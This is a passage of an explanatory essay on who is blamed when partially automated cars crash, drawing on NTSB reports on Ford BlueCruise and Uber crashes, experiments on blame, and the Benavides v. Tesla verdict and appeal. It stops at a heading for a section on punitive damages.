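This matters for her prosecution. Pennsylvania State Police charged her with homicide in September 2024. Her lawyer said state law requires a court to find that her intoxication was the cause, according to Associated Press' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E charged* (2024). Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument about blame would raise a similar question: whether a sober and attentive driver could have prevented the deaths. But she would struggle to use it as an excuse,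 because if her speed would have left even a sober driver too little time, she was also at fault for driving that fast.

Even so, Ford's software let her speed. Drivers could use BlueCruise without turning on the feature that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the cruising speed to them, and the evidence indicates that she did. Even with the feature on, drivers could set the car to travel up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB listed both her speeding and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise as contributing causes of the crash.

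### Why neither car braked

Both Fords had two systems that could have slowed them down. Neither did, and nothing had broken.

Both Fords were traveling faster than 65 mph. Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control to ignore, above that speed, any vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. At long range, radar can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard on a motorway for a bridge is also dangerous.

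The automatic emergency braking would engage only if the camera and radar together identified a hazard with a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to react to a stopped vehicle at night and at such speeds.

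Ford's manual did not specifically say that the cruise control would ignore stopped vehicles above 65 mph. It warned that the car might not detect vehicles without tail lights at night, but it also said that emergency braking for vehicles worked up to the car's top speed. A driver who had read the whole manual and watched BlueCruise slow behind moving cars for a year could reasonably expect it to slow for a stopped one. This weakens the argument that drivers accept the risk when they agree to the terms.

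Better braking could make such crashes much less deadly. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle when traveling at up to 62 mph, and to brake automatically at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had begun to brake at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. According to a study the NTSB cites, the lower speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

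### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB asked Ford to make its driver monitoring count repeated short glances away from the road, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it, and give alerts sooner. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to set tighter limits on speeding. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring and crash recording in all new Level 2 cars, and the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for how such systems should work.

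Much of this is already possible. To earn the top European safety rating, a car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. The San Antonio driver, who had looked away for at least 14 seconds out of 30, would have met that definition of distraction. We can't know whether another alert would have made him look up for long enough, since he had gone back to the screen after two earlier alerts.

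Ford's spokesperson responded that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents", and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations, as Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*. The cars may have worked as designed, but the NTSB criticized the design itself. The statement about alcohol also blurs an important difference between the crashes. In San Antonio, the drunk driver was the man in the Honda, and police saw no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver. If the Honda driver had been sober, his car might not have been in the Ford's path, but the Ford driver would still not have been looking at the road.

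Noble also reports Ford's position that the performance of its emergency braking and speed control was not a factor in either crash. The NTSB listed the emergency braking as a contributing cause in San Antonio and the integration of the speed control as one in Philadelphia. Ford has since prevented newer versions of BlueCruise from running with emergency braking turned off, but neither driver had turned it off. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the crashes would still have happened with the updated software.

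When the NTSB says that these drivers had an "adequate opportunity", it means only that they had enough time and a good enough view. In the same report, the NTSB accepts that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation and that warnings to stay engaged have limited effect. The San Antonio driver could have looked at the road, but many people in his position would have looked at the map. Both facts affect how much he deserves blame, but the NTSB included only the first in its probable cause.

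### Tempe: a professional supervisor

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. It was the first fatal collision between a self-driving test car and a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, alone at the wheel of the modified Volvo XC90, was paid to watch the road. The NTSB reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

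The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop. But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

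Uber's software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to prevent hard braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

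Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down toward the center console. Records showed that her phone was streaming the television show *The Voice*. Her defense was that she was only listening to it, but the NTSB concluded that the phone had distracted her visually. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. At roughly 44 mph, she would have had to start braking about 1.4 seconds before impact to stop in time, so she looked up too late. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

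The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their tendency to grow complacent. Five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom checked the recordings. The NTSB found that Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

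An employer can do a lot to keep a supervisor attentive. After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car, monitored them in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In 2026 a former Tesla manager alleged that Tesla had overworked its own safety operators. The claim did not come from an investigation, but if it is true, Tesla made an already difficult job harder for people who were less free than private owners to stop and rest.

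Only Vasquez was charged with a crime. In 2019 a prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Because of her plea, no jury compared her conduct with Uber's. Her case has become a standard example in discussions of the moral crumple zone.

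The Uber supervisor is easier to blame than most because she was paid to watch the road, Uber's rules banned phones, and she knew the software was unfinished. But Uber also knew the software was unfinished, and it had built a car that relied on her in an emergency and gave her 0.2 seconds of warning.

### When the driver overrides the car

A driver may still cause a crash while the automation is switched on. The NTSB found that the driver in a 2026 crash in Texas had overridden Tesla's Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. The driver in the 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, which led to the $243 million verdict against Tesla, had done the same.

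This is the reverse of a silent failure, because the driver gave the command. A longer warning or a better view of the road would be beside the point if he was already controlling the speed, and it would be unfair to blame the software for speed that came from his foot. (It is possible to press the wrong pedal by mistake, or to press the accelerator in the belief that the car will still brake if it has to. Pedal data alone cannot reveal what a driver intended.)

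The Texas finding is a good reason to distrust early reports that a car "was on Autopilot". Investigators can check such reports against vehicle data like Ford's. The BlueCruise computer in the Philadelphia car recorded whether the driver was overriding the system with the pedal or the wheel, and it registered no override before the impact. This ruled out driver override, the explanation that fits the Texas crash.

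### The open investigations of Tesla

The NTSB can only make recommendations, but NHTSA can order a recall. In two investigations, NHTSA has looked at whether people supervising Tesla's Full Self-Driving had enough warning or time to intervene. The first, PE25012, is a preliminary evaluation of cars that ran red lights or drove against traffic, and it covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA was still examining the question in late November 2026.

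The second, EA26002, concerns poor visibility. NHTSA began looking into this in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. It has since raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis, in which it tests a suspected defect more thoroughly and may then seek a recall. Noble described the investigation as continuing in spring 2026. Three NHTSA investigations of Ford's BlueCruise were also pending at the end of March, according to Shepardson.

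A finding that drivers had too little time would undercut the main justification for making them responsible, at least in that kind of crash. If drivers were found to have had enough time, that would support the manufacturer, although a driver may not use all the time available, as in San Antonio, where the driver used one of 12 seconds.

The visibility investigation also raises a problem with relying on a human backup, because low sun can dazzle a camera and a driver at the same moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and an attentive driver misses 1 in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1 hazard in 100,000. But if glare makes the driver miss half of the hazards that the software misses, 1 hazard in 2,000 gets through, which is 50 times as many.

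NHTSA's crash reports don't yet show how common any of this is. The agency began requiring companies to report serious Level 2 crashes in 2021. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. Tesla's cars notify the company of crashes automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when the NTSB called. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes, so a company may have few reports because its cars are safer or because it didn't learn of some crashes.

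## Whom people blame when driver and car both fail

The NTSB took more than a year to report on the crashes in San Antonio, Philadelphia and Tempe, but the public decides sooner who was at fault. Within about a week of the Tempe crash, the city's police chief told a newspaper that Uber would likely not be at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish thinks such early judgments follow a pattern.

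### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person operating an automated system can similarly protect the technology by absorbing the blame when it fails. She uses the term for cases where people hold someone responsible for a failure that person had only limited control over. Her main examples are a nuclear accident and a plane crash.

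In March 1979, more than a third of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe had accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. The backup pipes could not replace it because a worker had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

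Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made a serious mistake. But managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the clogged pipe, and the control room's designers had given the operators no direct reading of a crucial water level.

Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. One of the junior pilots wrongly pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. French investigators listed the frozen sensors, the cockpit's feedback, the training and the crew's responses among the causes. American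 news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

Elish argues that nobody has to plan this outcome. Engineers, managers and software come to share control of the system, but the rules still hold the operator responsible. US aviation rules, for instance, make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure counts as the pilot's. Ford reasoned similarly when it told the NTSB that BlueCruise had no defects or equipment failures.

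News coverage then spreads this account. Early reports on Three Mile Island relied on press releases from the plant's managers, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator. Later investigations described wider causes, but a journalist in a 1999 television documentary still said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps on.

To show that a driver is in a moral crumple zone, we need evidence both that the driver had little control and that people blamed the driver too much. The San Antonio driver had about 12 seconds to respond, so he is a weaker example than a driver who had only 2.

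The public also sometimes blames the machine. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. Elish discusses this case as a counterexample. The Therac-25 had clearly malfunctioned, its operators could tell only from patients who felt pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicized accidents in which the technology did what its designers intended.

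Two famous accidents are too few to show how common the pattern is, and a systematic search might find many more cases like the Therac-25. Experiments can at least test whether people tend to blame the human.

### Blame and the ability to act

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people blame a driver less when they think she was less able to prevent the crash. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about Robyn, whose partially automated car had been driving successfully for a long time. The car met a situation it did not know how to handle and asked Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed. The stories differed only in what Robyn had been doing:

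- watching the road and the car
- looking for a podcast for a few seconds
- thinking about dinner for a few seconds
- reading the news for a few minutes
- daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants rated how aware Robyn would be of the situation and whether Robyn could take control successfully. Then they rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were for the accident. All scales ran from 0 to 100.

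Participants understood that distraction makes a driver less able to act. Combining the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model gives Robyn, the driver, about 81 for awareness and 75 for ability when attentive, and about 34 and 41 when distracted. But participants held the distracted Robyn more responsible, at roughly 85 compared with 70 for the attentive Robyn. They rated the manufacturer's responsibility about 56 points lower than Robyn's and the car's about 65 points lower, and they did not shift blame to either when Robyn was less able to act.

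The ratings of ability made almost no difference to blame. Someone who thought Robyn 50 points less able assigned only about 3 or 4 points less responsibility. The true effect could be zero, or it could be modest, at as much as 11 points.

However, Robyn was less able to respond in these stories mostly because of distraction, which many people regard as a fault in itself. If participants blamed Robyn less for being unable to respond but more for looking at podcasts, the two effects could cancel out. The daydreaming stories should help separate them, because people don't decide to let their minds wander. Participants blamed the daydreamer about as much as the driver who had chosen to do something else. But they gave similar reasons in both cases, and Beckers and colleagues doubt that everyone took the distinction into account.

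More strikingly, participants assigned even the attentive driver, Robyn, about 70 points of blame out of 100, although Robyn was doing exactly what a Level 2 driver should do. The story did not say how many seconds Robyn had to react, but participants evidently assumed there was enough time, since they rated an attentive Robyn's ability at about 75. That assumption seems too optimistic, given the Volvo drivers who watched their cars run into a garbage bag. Some of the blame may therefore come from a mistaken belief about what drivers can do, which better information could correct. Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants about the research on supervision, and they say it is an open question whether doing so would change the ratings.

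### When human and machine make the same mistake

Robyn's story described the driver's behavior in detail and left out the manufacturer's, which may have made the driver easier to blame. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) used more evenly balanced stories. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and intervened to correct errors. Either driver could be a human or a machine, so the stories covered both a Level 2 car with a human supervisor and a car that monitors a human driver.

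In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly steered into a pedestrian and killed them. Participants blamed the driver who had made the mistake about 60 points more than the other driver on a 100-point scale, and whether that driver was human made no reliable difference. They were willing to blame a machine when it alone was at fault.

In other stories, the main driver headed toward a pedestrian and the second driver failed to swerve, so both made a mistake. Participants then blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies.

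| Participants | What they read | Extra points of blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 786 online volunteers | Short stories, all cars with two drivers | 16.9 |
| 382 online volunteers | Short stories, one human and one machine | 17.5 |
| 389 online volunteers | Dilemmas between killing one person and five | 3.6 |
| 375 people | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 2,000 people representative of the US population | The same kind of newspaper articles | 2.6 |

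In the representative sample, the human got more blame in 33 of the 40 demographic groups that Awad and Levine examined. But the average difference was small, with the human at about 68.5 points and the machine at about 66, compared with the 17-point gaps among online volunteers. The representative sample is the best evidence on what Americans in general think, and it suggests that they hold both responsible, but the human slightly more.

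A separate comparison comes closer to measuring a moral crumple zone, because it shows how adding a human supervisor changes the blame placed on a machine for the same mistake. Participants gave the machine 75.6 points of blame when it drove alone and killed the pedestrian, but 59.5 when a human supervisor also failed to act. A second machine in the supervisor's role did not reduce the blame on the main machine as much as a human did.

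Awad and Levine worry that jurors who share this tendency would put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve their cars. They note that before the 1960s people blamed crash injuries on bad driving, so carmakers had little reason to design cars that protected occupants until new laws required it.

### Experiments in which people blame the machine more

The Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* describes experiments by Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues on cars that share the driving with a human. When the automation caused a crash, participants blamed it and its manufacturer more than they blamed a driver who caused one. They also considered the crash more severe and thought the victim deserved more compensation. Liu attributes this to the stronger negative emotions that such crashes provoke.

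This does not contradict Awad and Levine, because in Liu's stories only one party was at fault. The wording may also have influenced participants. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) points out that the stories attributed the crash to a "malfunction" when the automation was at fault and to "inattentiveness" when the driver was. A malfunction sounds like a product defect, whereas everyone is inattentive sometimes.

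Zhang and colleagues gave 206 people in Britain six stories about accidents and near misses. Half read that the driver was an experienced person, and half that it was a computer with "an impeccable safety record". The events were otherwise identical. In five of the six stories, the computer received more blame than the person. The exception involved a bus, and a follow-up experiment traced it to how easily a human could have foreseen the danger. People seem to judge each kind of driver by what they expect it to be good at, and praising the computer's record probably raised their expectations.

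*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) also found that people blame automated cars more than human drivers for the same mistake, although they blame both less in difficult situations. Awad also worked on the study in which people blamed the human more, so a difference between research groups probably does not explain the conflict. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (2024) reports that participants also put high blame on others connected with an autonomous car, such as its manufacturer, but not when a human was driving.

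The studies differ mainly in whether a human was supposed to be supervising. Zhang and Franklin compared a machine driving alone with a person driving alone, so there was no supervisor to take the machine's share of the blame. Their results suggest that people hold machines to a high standard, while Awad and Levine's suggest that having a human supervisor leads people to apply that standard less strictly. Both findings can be true, but the second is the relevant one for a Level 2 car.

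Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, tested an arrangement in between, in which a human and a machine acted independently and contributed to the same harm. Across three studies with 628 people, participants blamed whichever one had broken a rule or norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. The extra blame on supervisors therefore seems to come from their being the person who is supposed to correct the machine, not simply from a bias against humans.

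People can also hold a machine partly responsible when it only gives advice. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, compared car warning systems with and without artificial intelligence. Participants divided responsibility between the driver and the warning system if the system used AI. A manufacturer that advertises its software as intelligent, rather than as a driving aid, may therefore attract blame it would otherwise have avoided.

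### Does a manual mode make the owner guilty?

*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) also reports that people hold humans less responsible as cars become more automated, partly because they think the humans have less control. This seems to conflict with Beckers and colleagues' finding that a driver's ability to act hardly mattered. One explanation is that people notice whether a car has a steering wheel but pay little attention to whether anybody could have used it in time.

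*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation. People in its experiments blamed a human more if the machine had a manual mode, even when the human lacked the time or ability to use it. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes one of the experiments, in which 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car in 2035 that was safer than a human driver. The car swerved into traffic and badly injured two people. Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode that the owner had chosen not to use.

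Participants still considered the manufacturer more liable than the owner, the opposite of Beckers' result. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants differed, but a likely reason is that Robyn had a duty to supervise and the owner in 2035 did not. A manual mode gave the manufacturer a smaller advantage, in that participants held it less liable than when the car could only drive itself.

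When Arnestad and colleagues offered 97 Americans a choice between two autonomous cars, most preferred the one with a manual mode, even though it cost 10% more and the car drove better by itself.

### What the driver might deserve blame for

None of this shows that drivers deserve the blame they get. Beckers and colleagues hold that responsibility should not exceed a person's ability to control the outcome, a principle close to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's, so they think their participants blamed Robyn too much. But that conclusion assumes participants were judging Robyn's failure to take over. They may have been judging an earlier decision to rely on the car, like the drunk driver's decision to drink, or a failure to do a job Robyn had accepted.

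Participants in the study by Arnestad and colleagues blamed the owner less when the car had no manual mode, even though someone who buys such a car relies on the software more completely. This could still be blame for the decision to rely on the car, since an owner with a manual mode chose not to use it on that trip. But a manual mode also increased the blame on the human in a story where the software was less likely than a human to make a mistake, which made relying on it the safer choice. According to Dinerstein, the researchers think participants imagined that the human could have done better at that particular moment. That looks more like hindsight than a considered judgment about whether to trust the car.

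The idea that Robyn had accepted a job has better support. Many of Beckers' participants explained their ratings by saying that drivers are supposed to supervise, that Robyn had made a voluntary choice and commitment, or that drivers should know what the manual expects of them. The few who mentioned that people get distracted easily and react slowly held the driver less responsible.

Research outside driving has found a similar pattern. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people to imagine a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. It was unclear which member had caused it. Participants assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was another human, apparently because they saw the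 AI as less free to choose its actions. How much of a mind they thought the AI had did not explain the effect. Bank employees have more time to check a decision than drivers do, so the effect may differ in size for driving.

Awad and Levine's data complicate this reading. When both drivers failed, participants consistently blamed the human more than the machine, but they did not consistently blame the second driver more than the main one. If people blame supervisors for neglecting their job, they should also blame a machine that fails to correct a human. Perhaps participants think only a person can make a commitment and fail to honor it.

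Even if participants were judging the job Robyn accepted, they might be wrong to blame a driver who could not do it. A better experiment would tell participants that attentive drivers need 3 seconds to respond and that this driver had 2. It would also vary whether the driver chose to use the software or an employer required it. If participants blamed the driver less when there was too little time to respond, they would be taking ability into account once they knew the facts. If they blamed the driver less only when an employer required the software, they would be judging the decision to use the car.

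### Invented crashes and real ones

Few of the people making these judgments have much experience of supervising an automated car. Of Beckers' 250 participants, 137 had never driven a partially automated car and 64 rarely did. Half of those in the analysis were 25 or younger. Owners who have felt their attention drift might be more forgiving of the driver, or they might think they would have coped.

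"Responsible" can also mean several things, as in Ruth's case. Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included causing the crash, having a duty, being morally at fault and being legally answerable. A participant who gave Robyn 85 points may have meant only that watching the road was Robyn's job. Several of Awad and Levine's figures are averages of blame ratings and ratings of who caused the death. We can't tell from either set of numbers how many people think the driver should go to prison.

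The stories leave out most of what people learn after a real crash, such as photographs of the victim, statements from the company and lawyers' arguments. Awad and Levine note that people often act differently in real moral situations than they say they would, but that this may matter less when they judge somebody else. A larger problem is that the researchers decide which facts participants get. If Robyn's story had included a manager who knew about the fault and postponed the repair, participants might have blamed the manufacturer much more. Jurors hear evidence about the company's conduct, so we should not expect them to divide fault as these participants did.

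*Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a larger Korean experiment that comes closer to a juror's task. By March 2026, 6,200 people had watched animations of accidents, divided fault between the parties by percentage and set damages for pain and suffering. Some worked with legal terms and others with everyday language, to test whether thinking like a judge changes the result. But the autonomous cars in the experiment drive entirely by themselves, so it cannot show how people would treat a supervisor.

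Blame can also affect whether a case reaches court. Participants in Nyilasy's experiments put more responsibility on the human even when they had to imagine being that person, who had done nothing wrong. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A driver who thinks she should have caught the software's mistake may pay for the damage without asking what the manufacturer knew.

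## How courts have divided fault between driver and manufacturer

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found the driver, George McGee, mostly at fault for a fatal crash but also ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. Six years earlier, McGee's Tesla Model S had run a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, and killed a 22-year-old woman. "Oh my God, I wasn't looking," he told the 911 operator. According to Insurance Journal, the verdict was the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash.

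### The crash on Card Sound Road

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on before trial. On April 25, 2019, McGee was driving along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road, with Autopilot steering. The car's cruise control would not go above 45 mph there, so he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it.

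The car drove through a T-intersection where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. About 66 seconds before the crash, it had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed another message. By then the Tahoe was about 46 meters away, and hard braking from 62 mph takes about 55 meters on a dry road, so even a driver who braked instantly would have hit it, though at a lower speed.

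But McGee did not need the car's warning. He admitted that if he had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph. He could have started braking 9 seconds after it came into view and still stopped in time. He also said nothing had prevented him from acting.

### What each side argued

The plaintiffs were Angulo and Benavides's family. They did not dispute that McGee could have prevented the crash, or that in the last five seconds he was better placed to do so than Tesla was. Their case was about decisions Tesla had made much earlier. They said Autopilot had three design defects:

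- **It worked on the wrong roads.** The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads. Tesla could have enforced this with a map (known as geofencing), but the car let McGee use Autosteer on Card Sound Road.
- **It monitored drivers poorly.** It relied on hands on the steering wheel instead of a camera.
- **Its emergency braking did not cover hazards outside the car's lane**, such as the parked Tahoe.

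They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

McGee's history was the best evidence on monitoring. In three months of owning the car he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He often got around the lockouts by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On his last trip he had already struck out once and was one chime away from a second strikeout. These records count against both McGee, who repeatedly ignored alarms, and Tesla, which recorded the misuse and let him continue.

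Tesla blamed the crash entirely on McGee. Its lead trial lawyer, Joel Smith, pointed out that McGee had driven through the same intersection 30 or 40 times without crashing, and concluded, "The cause is that he dropped his cell phone" (Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*). The earlier trips show that McGee could handle the intersection when paying attention, but not whether he would have reached for the phone if he had been steering the car himself.

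The plaintiffs had trouble proving that McGee wouldn't have been distracted without Autopilot. Their expert Mary Cummings believed that he felt free to reach for the phone because he expected the car to cope. But she conceded that he might have been distracted anyway, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. McGee's testimony helped both sides. He said he knew that stopping at the sign was his job, but he had also believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

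### The verdict in dollars

In August 2025, after a three-week trial, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and those of Angulo at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla owes only 33% of these sums.

| Compensatory damages, in millions | Benavides's parents | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
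| Full losses | $59.00 | $70.00 | $129.00 |
| McGee's share (67%) | $39.53 | $46.90 | $86.43 |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $19.47 | $23.10 | $42.57 |

News reports usually gave only Tesla's share, as two amounts of $19.5 million and $23.1 million. Together, these are 33% of the full $129 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, so the verdict did not require him to pay his 67%.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla's 33% share of the fault does not reduce this amount, which is more than four-fifths of what Tesla has to pay.

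### Why both can be at fault

A company may have to pay for a crash that the driver admits he caused, because an accident can have more than one cause. In a hypothetical case, a landlord removes a building's smoke alarms to stop complaints about the noise. A tenant then falls asleep while smoking and starts a fire that kills a neighbor. The neighbor would have lived if the tenant had put out his cigarette or if the alarms had sounded, so the tenant's carelessness doesn't excuse the landlord.

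The Miami jury likewise found that McGee's negligence and a defect in the car were both legal causes of the harm. One test under Florida law is whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Foreseeable use can include misuse, and Tesla had good reason to expect that a driver with 23 strikeouts would look away again.

A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect without having been careless. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla on appeal, notes that the plaintiffs tried the case entirely on strict liability, which concerns the condition of the product. The finding against Tesla therefore does not necessarily mean that its engineers behaved badly, though the punitive damages imply serious misconduct.

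The jury divided fault by judgment, without a formula. Another jury hearing the same evidence might have assigned Tesla 20% of the fault, which would have lowered the compensatory damages it owed to $25.8 million.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On July 9, business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting the company, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

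#### The driver's conduct

Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash, because he overrode the cruise control and looked away. It added that no car in 2019 would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" If that is right, better emergency braking would not have saved Benavides, so one of the three alleged defects would not support holding Tesla liable.

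It is a weaker answer to the other two. If the car had blocked Autopilot on Card Sound Road, or suspended McGee's use of it after his third strikeout, it would not have needed to override his foot on the accelerator. He would have been steering the car himself, and perhaps would have left the phone on the floor. Cummings thought the changes Tesla made in its later recall would probably have stopped him from using Autopilot that day. But he might have crashed anyway, which seems to be Tesla's best argument on liability.

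#### Features that other cars lacked

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that manufacturers have no duty to add features that were not standard when they built the car. Florida law judges a design by what was known when it was made, and the Chamber says geofencing, camera monitoring and braking for hazards outside the lane were not industry custom in 2019. Some of these features would also have had drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing and get hit from behind.

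The Chamber is right to warn against hindsight, but its point is much stronger for the braking than for the other two features. GM's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, worked only on mapped highways and monitored the driver with a camera. Tesla words its argument more carefully, saying that the plaintiffs' experts never identified a comparable 2019 car with *all* of the features.

The Chamber also objects that the plaintiffs would require these features only because Tesla had included Autopilot, so a company could avoid liability by offering no driver assistance. But a product that creates a new risk may need a new safeguard. A chainsaw needs a chain brake that a handsaw doesn't, and few would say that requiring one discourages chainsaws. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot created such a risk by encouraging drivers to stop watching.

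#### Obvious dangers

Florida does not require warnings about obvious risks, and the Chamber says everyone knows that it is dangerous to speed through a stop sign while looking for a phone. That is true in any car, but it is less obvious what the car will do while the driver is looking for the phone, and McGee was wrong about that. Tesla replies that it warned him in the manual and on the screen, and that he neither read nor followed the warnings. Whether he had read the manual was in dispute before the trial.

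#### The punishment

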